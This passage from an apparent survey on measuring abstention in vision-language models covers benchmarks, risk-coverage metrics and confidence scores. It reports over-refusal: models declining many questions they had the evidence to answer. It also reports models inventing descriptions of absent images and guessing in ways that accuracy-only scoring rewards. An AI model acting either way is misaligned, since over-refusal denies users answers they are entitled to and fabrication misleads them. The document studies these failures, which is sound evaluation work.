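The average refusal rate across 28 models was 21.3%, with individual rates from 7.4% (QVQ-72B) to 55.3% (Llama-3.2-90B). These rates are low partly because Zhu and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of five strong models had tried to answer it, which excluded the questions that models readily decline. The rates are therefore a fair basis for comparing models on hard cases, but a poor estimate of how often models decline unanswerable questions in general.

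The labels are also debatable. The largest group is subjective questions, and a person could reasonably answer that a photograph does evoke the feeling asked about. For a false premise, correcting the mistake is more helpful than saying "I don't know". The grader also counts indirect replies such as "This is a complex question" as refusals, so some of the credit goes to vague answers. Most importantly, MoHoBench has no answerable questions, so a program that always replies "I can't answer that" would get a perfect refusal rate.

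### Questions that depend on retrieved evidence

Many systems search for documents or pictures before they answer. For example, a user might photograph a building and ask when it opened, and the system would then give the model several passages it found. Whether the question is answerable depends on those passages as well as the photograph.

VLM-DeflectionBench tests abstention with 2,775 questions from six existing datasets. Moratelli, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, call an abstention, such as "Sorry, I cannot answer", a "deflection". They paired each question with evidence that contains the answer and with distractors, which are similar passages or pictures that don't contain it. They asked every question under four conditions. GPT-4o graded each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and agreed with human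 graders more than 92% of the time.

| Evidence supplied | What the model should do | GPT-5: right / declined / wrong | Claude Opus 4: right / declined / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Decline unless it knows the answer | 23.7 / 1.5 / 74.8 | 6.7 / 65.0 / 28.3 |
| Correct evidence only | Answer | 73.1 / 14.3 / 12.6 | 49.1 / 41.7 / 9.2 |
| Correct evidence and distractors | Answer | 59.5 / 15.0 / 25.5 | 32.1 / 59.4 / 8.5 |
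| Distractors only | Decline | 4.1 / 61.2 / 34.7 | 0.7 / 88.3 / 11.1 |

These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. Claude Opus 4 declined most of the questions it should have declined, but it also declined 41.7% of those for which it had exactly the evidence it needed. GPT-5 was much more useful when the evidence was good, but gave three times as many wrong answers as Claude Opus 4 when the evidence was bad. Some open models rarely abstained. Given only distractors, Qwen2.5-VL-32B declined 13.7% of the questions and got 83.9% wrong.

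The benchmark also covers conflicts between text and images, with 266 questions for which the correct evidence was a picture. Claude Opus 4 got 35.3% of these right when the distractors were also pictures, but 28.9% when they were text. A smaller model, Keye-1.5-8B, fell from 9.4% to 0.9% and declined 82.8% of the questions. These were false abstentions, since the right picture was available each time. A test containing only questions with missing evidence would have counted such abstentions as correct.

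Moratelli and colleagues needed questions that models could not answer from memory, so they kept a question only if four open models all got it wrong without retrieved evidence. This filter and later checks left 5.1% of the original pool. Stronger models could still answer some of the questions without any evidence: GPT-5 got 23.7% right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 27.0%. The two standards are therefore hard to separate for knowledge questions, because a question that no model can answer from memory today may be easy for next year's model. The evaluator can solve this by instructing the model to use only the supplied evidence, as Moratelli and colleagues did, but should then decide in advance how to score a correct answer that came from memory.

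### Models that answer without the image

An evaluator could also create unanswerable questions with very little effort by deleting the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that did this, which show why a test should include such inputs but handle them carefully.

Phantom-0 asks models 200 questions about images without supplying any images. The questions cover 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates. On average, the leading models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described nonexistent images more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate reading "BYR 3342". When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

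This rate probably underestimates how often models make up an image. The grader, GPT-5, excluded any reply that mentioned a missing image or showed any uncertainty, so an invented description containing the word "probably" did not count as a mirage.

The prompt's wording made a large difference. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90 to 100% of the time. The models reported the missing image more often in the companies' chat interfaces than through the API, but adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of that advantage. A missing-image test should therefore use the same interface and instructions as the deployed system.

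The other experiment measured how often models correctly answer existing benchmark questions without the image. Across four leading models and six benchmarks, accuracy without images averaged 70 to 80% of accuracy with them. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 got 43.8% right without the images and 61.5% with them, a ratio of 71%.

Part of that ratio is luck. MicroVQA offers up to five options, so random guessing would get at least 20% right, which is a third of GPT-5.1's score with images. But 43.8% is far above 20%, and the rest must come from clues in the text, general knowledge or exposure to the questions in training. These cases are awkward for an abstention test because the model has no visual evidence and should abstain, yet ordinary grading rewards a correct answer.

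Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without its image. With three models, this left 240 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in a medical benchmark and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro, a general academic benchmark. Chance alone could waste about half the questions, because if three models each guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of them. The procedure also skews the remaining set towards questions whose text suggests a wrong answer. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions with the images, less than random guessing would give. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the cleaned sets only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

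They also found that GPT-5.1 usually did worse when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when the image was removed without comment. Developers who use the guessing instruction to find questions that can be answered without the image, as many do, will therefore miss some. An evaluator should remove the image without telling the model, both when screening questions and when testing whether a model declines to answer.

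Wrong images are worth including as well as missing ones. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) pairs each question with four images: the right one, an all-black one, a wrong one from the same domain and a wrong one from another domain. For a question about a chest X-ray, these might be the patient's own X-ray, a black square, another patient's X-ray and a photograph of an invoice. The held-out test has 1,000 questions, so 4,000 inputs. A reply to a wrong image is acceptable if it points out the problem or describes what the image really shows. Before any special training, the tested models produced mirages on 45 to 88% of the invalid inputs.

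Wrong images from the same domain matter most, because in practice files get mixed up with similar files. Replies to these images are also the hardest to label. Two human annotators disagreed about 46 of 140 such replies, compared with 13 of 140 replies to black images. A benchmark that relies on black images gets more consistent labels but leaves out the more dangerous mistake.

The type of question can also affect how often a model abstains. When *OneScene-Bench* (2026) removed the images from 1,300 questions about scenes seen from several angles, three of four open models never declined to answer. The fourth, Gemma-4-31B, declined 593 of 600 questions about consistency and spatial reasoning but only 21 of 700 counting questions, so its overall rate of 47% is far from its rate on either group. Gemma would have looked almost perfect on a test with only spatial questions, and almost as bad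 as the other models on one with only counting questions.

### Putting the test together

Each unanswerable item should have an answerable counterpart that differs from it as little as possible. In the kitchen example, the evaluator could show two photographs, one with the cupboard door open and one with it closed, and ask how many plates are in the cupboard. The right answer is "six" for the first and "I can't tell" for the second. A system that always answers or always declines will get at least one of them wrong.

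Using the same question in answerable and unanswerable cases also prevents a model from using the wording to decide when to abstain. MoHoBench's questions average 17 words, so mixing them with much shorter answerable ones would let a model score well by abstaining on long questions. HallusionBench's no-image questions could be paired with the same questions asked with an image, but only after someone has labelled which no-image questions are unanswerable.

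Someone then has to check that the unanswerable twin really is unanswerable, because a substitute image may happen to show what the question asks about. Ahmed and colleagues found only 2 plausible cases of this among 3,000 same-domain pairs, but experience with UNK-VQA suggests that automatic edits fail much more often. When checkers disagree about an item, it is better to leave it out of the main score than to let a narrow majority decide what counts as an error.

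The results for the two kinds of question belong in separate columns: the share of answerable questions that the system got right, and the share of unanswerable ones that it declined. If the report also gives a combined score, it must state the share of unanswerable items, because that share can decide which system wins. Let *A* be accuracy on answerable questions, *D* the share of unanswerable questions declined, and *u* the share of unanswerable questions in the test. The combined score is

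(1 − *u*) × *A* + *u* × *D*

The next table applies this formula to results already described. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the answerable questions come with only correct evidence, and the unanswerable ones come with only distractors. The LLaVA-1.6 rows use UNK-VQA, on which Hasanov and colleagues also tried a prompt that encourages the model to abstain.

| System | *A* | *D* | Score with 10% unanswerable | Score with 50% unanswerable |
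|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.1 | 61.2 | 71.9 | 67.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49.1 | 88.3 | 53.0 | 68.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6, ordinary prompt | 37.5 | 33.2 | 37.1 | 35.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6, abstention prompt | 6.1 | 93.8 | 14.9 | 50.0 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 100 | 10.0 | 50.0 |

When 10% of the questions are unanswerable, GPT-5, which abstains less often, beats Claude Opus 4 by 19 points. At 50%, Claude is narrowly ahead, although neither model's replies have changed. They tie at about 47%. For LLaVA-1.6, the abstention prompt appears very harmful at 10% and very helpful at 50%. But the last row shows that a program that ignores the question does just as well at 50%.

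*BERAG* (2026) reports a similar reversal for a retrieval system, which should decline whenever the document containing the answer is missing from the search results. With one retrieved document per question, the answer document was missing 86.9% of the time, so declining every question scored 86.9%, higher than a trained model's 84.0%. With five documents, it was missing 51.0% of the time, and the same kind of trained model scored 57.8%, higher than the 51.0% from declining every question.

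The best choice of *u* is the share of real users' questions that are unanswerable, if the evaluator has records to estimate it from. Otherwise, a 50/50 mix is convenient for building pairs, but the resulting score is a poor guide to performance on a service where one photograph in twenty is unusable. If the evaluator publishes *A* and *D*, readers can recompute the score with their own share. Including a row for a system that declines every question shows how much of a score requires no ability.

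## Measuring the trade-off between answering and being wrong

Published evaluations usually summarize the trade-off between coverage and risk in one or two numbers. They use several different measures, which can rank the same systems differently.

Ten invented answers to yes/no questions are enough to compare them. The table lists the answers from most to least confident. Each row gives the coverage and risk if the system answers only that question and those above it.

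| Questions answered | Confidence of the last one | Last answer | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | .97 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | .95 | wrong | 30% | 33.3% |
| 4 | .90 | right | 40% | 25.0% |
| 5 | .85 | right | 50% | 20.0% |
| 6 | .80 | right | 60% | 16.7% |
| 7 | .70 | wrong | 70% | 28.6% |
| 8 | .65 | right | 80% | 25.0% |
| 9 | .55 | wrong | 90% | 33.3% |
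| 10 | .52 | wrong | 100% | 40.0% |

### The risk-coverage curve and coverage at risk

Let *n* be the number of questions, and let *e*ᵢ be 1 if the *i*-th most confident answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the system answers only its *k* most confident questions, then

- coverage = *k* / *n*
- risk *R*(*k*) = (*e*₁ + … + *e*ₖ) / *k*

The risk-coverage curve plots *R*(*k*) against *k*/*n*, so it shows how often the answers would be wrong at each level of coverage. Risk does not always rise with coverage. In the example, it jumps to 33.3% at the third answer, falls to 16.7% at the sixth and then rises to 40%.

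Coverage at risk (C@R) is the largest *k*/*n* for which *R*(*k*) is no more than a stated limit. In practice, it is the largest share of questions the system can answer without exceeding the error rate users will accept. In the example, coverage is 60% at 20% risk and 20% at 10% risk.

C@R uses the test answers to find the best threshold, so it measures the best result the confidence scores allow. A deployed system has to fix its threshold beforehand and may do worse.

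The wrong answer at .95 lowers coverage more than any other error. If the model had given the same wrong answer with a confidence of .60, its accuracy would still be 60%, but its coverage at 10% risk would rise from 20% to 50%. A system that gives one wrong answer needs nine right ones to bring its risk down to 10%, and 99 to bring it down to 1%.

Very low risk limits are hard to measure on a small benchmark. At 10% coverage of HallusionBench's 951 image questions, a system answers 95, and a single error puts the risk above 1%.

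### Averages over the whole curve

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the risks at every level of coverage. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, use the simplest version:

AURC = (*R*(1) + *R*(2) + … + *R*(*n*)) / *n*

A lower AURC is better, and the ten answers give 0.222. If all six right answers came before the four wrong ones, AURC would be 0.113, and a random order would average 0.4, the same as the overall error rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as the expected risk if the target coverage were picked uniformly at random. Few people would run a real service that way, so AURC is better suited to comparing methods than to predicting how a particular product will behave.

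Even a perfect order leaves an AURC of 0.113 here, because the model gets four questions wrong. AURC therefore measures accuracy and ranking together. As *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out, a weak model has a high AURC even if its scores separate right from wrong perfectly. There are two common corrections:

- Excess AURC subtracts the best possible value: 0.222 − 0.113 = 0.109.
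- Relative AURC divides that difference by the gap between random and perfect order: 0.109 / (0.4 − 0.113) = 0.38. Perfect order scores 0 and random order 1, so these confidence scores achieve 62% of the possible improvement.

A percentage reduction in AURC is also hard to judge without knowing the lowest AURC the model could reach. In the ten-answer example, even perfect scores would cut AURC by only 49%. *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (Ren and Chandra, 2026) reports an average reduction of 16.64% on 963 questions about videos. Ren and Chandra stress that their method ranks the risk of existing answers and does not detect hallucinations. AURC treats every wrong answer alike, whether the model misread the image, relied on prior knowledge or got the arithmetic wrong.

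Some papers instead report the area under the rejection-accuracy curve (AURAC). This curve plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share of questions withheld, so the area is the average accuracy over all levels of abstention, and higher is better. If both areas use the same points, AURAC equals 1 − AURC (0.778 in the example), so reporting both adds no information. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) reports AURAC alongside other measures for models that accept images, audio and video.

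AURC values from different papers are often not comparable. Some authors multiply them by 100 and others by 1,000. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides by the width of the curve, which would give 0.224 for the ten answers. That difference is trivial, but the treatment of ties can matter much more. If the model had stated 95% confidence for all ten answers, a program that broke ties by their order in the file could report anything from 0.113 to 0.738, depending on that order. *ShiftGuard* (2026) avoids this by averaging the risk over random orderings of the tied answers, which would give the correct value of 0.4.

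### Ranking without accuracy

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Among all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it is the share in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

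Six right and four wrong answers make 24 right-wrong pairs. The wrong answer at .95 outranks four right ones, and the wrong answer at .70 outranks one. The other 19 pairs are in the correct order, so AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79.

A model that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time can have the same AUROC, although the second is far safer to use. AUROC is therefore useful for comparing confidence scores on one model's answers, but comparisons between models should also report accuracy.

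### Criticism of AURC

AURC gives confident errors much more weight than other errors. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show this by rewriting AURC as a weighted sum of errors. An error in position *i* from the top adds

(1/*i* + 1/(*i* + 1) + … + 1/*n*) / *n*

In the example, the error at .95 adds 0.143, almost two thirds of the 0.222 total, while the error at .52 adds 0.010. The imbalance grows with the size of the test. On 951 questions, an error in first place counts nearly eleven times as much as one in the middle.

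Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this makes AURC misleading. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a method had higher accuracy and better ranking than its rival but a worse AURC. A handful of confident errors among 446 caused the reversal. Many of the most confident errors were on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the dataset's labels.

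Their replacement is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). Generalized risk divides the number of wrong answers given by all *n* questions, including the withheld ones, whereas ordinary risk divides it by the *k* questions answered. Averaged over all thresholds, it tells an evaluator what share of all incoming questions would receive a wrong answer. With accuracy *a*, the formula is

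AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *a* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*)² / 2

For the ten answers this is (5/24) × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4² / 2 = 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13. The second term depends only on accuracy, so 0.08 is the lowest AUGRC this model could reach at its current accuracy. Improving either accuracy or AUROC always improves AUGRC, which is not true of AURC.

The next table shows how each measure responds when the error at .95 moves to .60, and when the order is perfect.

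| Measure | Original order | Error moved to .60 | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage at 20% risk | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Coverage at 10% risk | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| AURC | 0.222 | 0.129 | 0.113 |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.96 | 1 |
| AUGRC | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets and found that replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets.

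But the extra weight on confident errors is not always a flaw. Suppose two systems each get six of ten questions right. System A ranks one wrong answer first, then all six right ones, then the other three wrong ones. System B ranks three right answers first, then three wrong, three right and one wrong.

| System | AUROC | AUGRC | AURC | Coverage at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0% |
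| B | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 30% |

A has the better overall ranking and the better AUGRC, but its risk never falls below 14%, while B can answer three questions without an error. B is the better choice for a service that must keep errors very rare, and it has the better AURC. AUGRC suits a general comparison of confidence scores, but an evaluator who has a specific risk limit should report coverage at that limit.

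Neither AURC nor AUGRC reflects how harmful each error is. Misreading the dose on a medicine label and miscounting cups on a table each count as one error. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same AURC although one makes much more harmful errors, and that AURC can even favour the more harmful system. This applies to any measure that uses only the order of right and wrong answers, including AUGRC.

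### Putting a price on errors

Effective Reliability deals with cost by setting a penalty *c* for a wrong answer. Whitehead and colleagues introduced it for visual question answering. With yes/no questions, each right answer earns 1, each wrong answer earns −*c* and each abstention earns 0, so

Effective Reliability = (number right − *c* × number wrong) / *n*

It measures how useful the system is, on average per question, if a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a right answer does good. For the ten answers, the results depend heavily on *c*:

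| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Score with *c* = 1 | Score with *c* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.4 | −1.4 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.2 | −3.4 |

With *c* = 1, answering the top six or the top eight is best. With *c* = 10, answering only the top two is best, because the confident error in third place would lose more points than all the right answers could gain. Perfect abstention would score 0.6, the model's accuracy, whatever the penalty.

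The penalty also determines when a system should answer. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, and abstaining earns 0. Answering is better when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

The threshold is then 50% for *c* = 1, 75% for *c* = 3, 91% for *c* = 10 and 99% for *c* = 100. This is equivalent to Chow's 1970 rule with a rejection penalty of 1/(1 + *c*).

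Confidence scores are often too high to use directly in this rule. The ten answers have an average confidence of 79% and an accuracy of 60%. With *c* = 10, a system that treated the scores as probabilities would answer the three questions with confidence above .91, get one wrong and score −0.8, while a system that answered nothing would score 0.

On yes/no questions, a penalty of *c* = 1 doesn't discourage guessing. A coin flip on a balanced set is right half the time, so it earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average, the same as abstaining. A model that picks the likelier of "yes" and "no" always has a confidence of at least 50%, so by the rule it never has a reason to abstain. An evaluator who wants to discourage guesses on HallusionBench needs a penalty above 1. With *c* = 3, a coin flip loses one point per question on average.

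### The first results in visual question answering

Whitehead and colleagues applied these measures to four models in 2022, using about 106,000 test questions from VQA v2. Ten people answered each question in their own words, so a model's answer can earn partial credit, and risk is the average credit lost. The table shows coverage at four risk limits for CLIP-ViL, the most accurate of the four models at 70.01%.

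| How the system decides what to answer | 1% risk | 5% risk | 10% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own highest probability | 6.83% | 34.08% | 54.00% | 82.30% |
| Recalibrated probability | 12.43% | 36.02% | 54.03% | 82.54% |
| Trained selector | 15.66% | 37.92% | 55.81% | 82.74% |
| Perfect abstention | 65.71% | 71.86% | 77.79% | 87.51% |

The selector helped much more at 1% risk than at 20%, where it added less than half a point. Measuring only at 20% would have made training it seem hardly worthwhile. Even with the selector, the system at 1% risk answered fewer than a quarter as many questions as it could have with perfect abstention.

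A more accurate model did not always have better coverage at low risk. ViLBERT was 2.5 points less accurate than CLIP-ViL but, using its own probabilities, could answer slightly more questions (7.49%) at 1% risk.

On Effective Reliability with a penalty of *c* = 100 for each wrong answer, CLIP-ViL scored about −21.6 per question when it answered everything. With a selector and a threshold chosen on separate questions, it scored 0.08, answering 11.37% of questions at a risk of 0.60%. With such a large penalty, a few mistakes in the answer key could distort the result, so Whitehead and colleagues inspected the answers marked wrong. Most of the marks were fair, and correcting the unfair ones did not change the rankings.

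These models are long out of date, so the percentages say little about current systems.

### Comparing systems at the same coverage

A model that abstains in its own words has no threshold to adjust, so it gives one point on the trade-off graph instead of a curve. That makes it hard to compare with a system that uses a threshold. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions and the second to 8%. But the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

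To compare two systems at matched coverage, the evaluator measures the share of questions answered by the model that declines some questions, sets the other system's threshold so that it answers the same share, and compares the two risks.

Counting only wrong answers can make random abstention look like progress. Suppose a system would get six of ten answers right and four wrong, but withholds five at random. On average, it gives two wrong answers instead of four, which halves the number of hallucinations, but it also gives three right answers instead of six. Its risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, is still 40% because random abstention is no more likely to remove a wrong answer than a right one.

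Common single-number scores hide the trade-off between answering and being wrong because each assumes a fixed value for abstention. Overall accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, while the hallucination rate (the share of all questions answered wrongly) counts it as a right one. Accuracy minus hallucination rate, which is the same as Effective Reliability with *c* = 1, scores an abstention halfway between a wrong answer and a right one.

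The results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on VLM-DeflectionBench illustrate the problem. The next table recalculates them as coverage and risk.

| Evidence supplied | GPT-5: coverage / risk | Claude Opus 4: coverage / risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correct evidence only | 85.7% / 14.7% | 58.3% / 15.8% |
| Correct evidence and distractors | 85.0% / 30.0% | 40.6% / 20.9% |

With correct evidence only, GPT-5 answered far more questions than Claude and was wrong slightly less often when it answered. Claude gave fewer wrong answers in total (9.2% of questions against 12.6%) only because it answered fewer questions. With distractors added, Claude had lower risk but also lower coverage. An evaluator would need GPT-5's confidence scores and its risk at 40.6% coverage to say which model abstained better.

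Lower risk at matched coverage can come from better answers or from better choices about what to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate the two. Let *r*₀ be the original model's risk when it answers everything, *v* the coverage, *G* the net gain in right answers divided by the number of questions answered, and *D* the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. Then

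risk = *r*₀ / *v* − *G* − *D* × (1 − *v*) / *v*

In the example, a threshold of .80 withholds four answers, three of them wrong. The answers don't change, so *G* is 0, and the risk is 0.4/0.6 − 0.75 × 0.4/0.6 = 0.167. If the system withheld four answers at random, *D* would average 0.4 and the risk would be 0.4 again.

Zhang and colleagues used this formula on text-only models trained with rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones. Of the questions these models declined, the original model would have got an average of 84.3% wrong. The figure was 59.5% for a threshold on the original model's plain token probabilities and 84.6% for a stronger confidence score. The trained models still had lower risk because they had also become better at answering. Comparing them only with the weaker score would have overstated how much the training improved their decisions about when to abstain.

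### Scoring a whole control pair

The measures so far treat each question separately, but on HallusionBench an evaluator will also want risk and coverage for whole control pairs. The benchmark does not officially define either, and the main difficulty is deciding how to count a pair when the system answers only one version.

The simple rule from the discussion of HallusionBench's scoring counts a pair as answered only if the system answers every version. But a system could then give a wrong answer to the edited image, withhold its answer to the original, and have the error disappear from the pair results. A better rule gives each pair one of three outcomes:

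- passed: the system answers every version, and every answer is right
- failed: the system gives at least one wrong answer, whether or not it withholds others
- incomplete: the system gives no wrong answer but withholds at least one version

With *P*, *F* and *I* as the numbers of passed, failed and incomplete pairs,

- pair coverage = (*P* + *F*) / (*P* + *F* + *I*)
- pair risk = *F* / (*P* + *F*)

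A half-answered pair counts as an abstention if the answer given is right and as a failure if it is wrong. This seems fair, because abstaining on one image doesn't help a user who gets a wrong answer on another. The same rule works for groups of three or more. On groups that contain only image questions, the official question-pair accuracy equals pair coverage × (1 − pair risk), so these two measures show how much abstentions and wrong answers each lower the score.

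Suppose the ten answers belong to five pairs: .99 right with .95 wrong, .97 right with .55 wrong, .90 right with .85 right, .80 right with .65 right, and .70 wrong with .52 wrong. Lowering the threshold gives these results:

| Threshold | Questions answered | Passed | Failed | Incomplete | Pair coverage | Pair risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .97 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0% | none answered |
| .80 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 40% | 50% |
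| .70 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 60% | 67% |
| .52 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 60% |

At a threshold of .80, the system looks fairly reliable on single questions, with 60% coverage and 17% risk, but on pairs it has 40% coverage and 50% risk. The first pair explains much of the difference because the model is almost equally confident in both answers but only one is right, as happens when it repeats a textbook answer for an edited image. At .70, the simple rule would have left out the wrong answer in the last pair, giving a risk of 50% instead of 67%.

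Pair results are stricter than most users need, since a user normally has only one image. But they show whether the answers follow the evidence, so they should be reported alongside the single-question results.

### Whether accuracy scores reward guessing

The best-known argument for changing how benchmarks treat abstention is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025). The paper compares language models to students taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank answer. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers use such scores to choose models and training methods, so they end up with models that guess.

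The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), reviews ten influential benchmarks and finds that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. It also reports that OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. But o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

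They also tested a simple remedy on four models. Each model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The table gives accuracy and net score, which is Effective Reliability with *c* = 1. The last column shows results when the prompt also included how abstentions would be scored.

| Model | Accuracy: without / with remedy | Net score: without / with remedy | Net score, scoring stated: without / with remedy |
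|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.43 / 0.52 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.05 / 0.28 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.02 / 0.21 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.07 / 0.14 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

The remedy reduced accuracy but raised the net score for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question so that a model can use it to decide whether to guess or abstain. They express the error penalty as an equivalent reward for abstaining. For example, a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer and 75% credit for "I don't know" both make it best to answer only when confidence exceeds 75%.

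The experiment supports penalizing errors more strongly than it supports stating the penalties in the prompt. The remedy achieved a higher net score even when the prompt didn't mention scoring. It also achieved higher accuracy when the prompt told models to make their best guess, but under a different procedure in which the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) supports the incentive argument. None of four leading text benchmarks gives credit for abstaining, and on the multiple-choice ones guessing raises the expected score even of a model that knows nothing. But answer keys also contain mistakes, and an audit of MMLU, one of the four, found errors in about 6.5% of its questions. A model that sensibly declines a faulty question gets the same zero as one that answers a sound question incorrectly.

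Kalai and colleagues themselves concede one of several objections to the argument. People rarely state an error penalty when they ask a question, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use. A model might abstain when unsure on such a test but still guess when a user shows it a blurred label.

Telling a model the penalty may also not be enough to make it decide well when to abstain. The four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

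When Zhang and colleagues retrained a model with different rewards for abstaining, the share of questions it answered barely changed. This weakens the assumption that better scoring rules will readily produce better abstention, although the study tested only one training method on text-only questions.

It may also be reasonable to optimise for accuracy if something else handles abstention. Zhang and colleagues trained models only for accuracy, then applied a threshold to a separate confidence score. At matched coverage, average risk was 1.5 to 9.4 points lower than with three methods that train the model to abstain. The accuracy training often made the model's own confidence signals worse, as Kalai and colleagues might expect, but refitting the separate score largely made up for this. On this evidence, the harm comes from deploying the most accurate model without a way to abstain.

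Any score that treats abstention separately depends on correctly identifying which replies are abstentions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which tests stated scoring rules on open models, compared a language-model grader with a fixed rule that looks for abstention in the first sentence. On 240 random replies, the language model matched the researchers' labels 97.1% of the time and the fixed rule 83.8%. Two of the study's planned conclusions changed when the fixed rule was used for grading.

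## Getting a confidence score for each answer

All of these measures need a confidence score for each answer. Methods for getting one differ in how much access to the model they need and how many times they run it. On yes/no questions, a score that takes little compute is often as good as one that takes a lot.

| Score | What the evaluator does | Access needed | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
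| Token probability or entropy | Reads it off while the model answers | Token probabilities | 1 |
| Stated confidence | Asks for a number along with the answer | Text only | 1 |
| P(true) | Shows the model its answer and asks whether it is true | Token probabilities | 2 |
| Agreement across rephrasings | Asks *k* reworded questions and counts matching answers | Text only | 1 + *k* |
| Semantic entropy | Samples *N* more answers and measures how much their meanings vary | Text only | 1 + *N* |
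| Image masking | Hides part of the image and measures how the probabilities change | Token probabilities and sometimes attention weights | 2 |
| Trained selector | Trains a separate model to predict whether the answer is right | Depends on the selector | 1, plus the selector |

### Token probability and entropy

The simplest score for a yes/no answer is the probability of the word the model chose. A common alternative is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

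*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Lower entropy means higher confidence. If "yes" and "no" are the only options, entropy is 0.69 when each has a probability of 50%, 0.58 when the more likely one has 73%, and 0.20 when it has 95%. Entropy always falls as the more likely word's probability rises, so ranking answers by entropy or by that probability gives the same order. A paper that reports both scores for yes/no questions has tested only one method, and both will have the same AUROC and AURC.

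Longer answers have an entropy for each token, and the evaluator can take the average or the maximum. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, which compares confidence scores on twelve open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The maximum worked slightly better, but the temperature mattered much more than this choice.

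The sampling temperature *T* divides every logit before the softmax, like the constant in temperature scaling. A low temperature makes almost every answer look certain. At *T* = 0.1, a logit gap of 1 between two words becomes a gap of 10, so the more likely word's probability rises from 73% to 99.995%. Seifi and colleagues generated answers at *T* = 0.1, and maximum entropy from the same pass had an average AUROC of 0.62 on short answers. When they ran the model again at *T* = 1 only to measure entropy, AUROC rose to 0.75.

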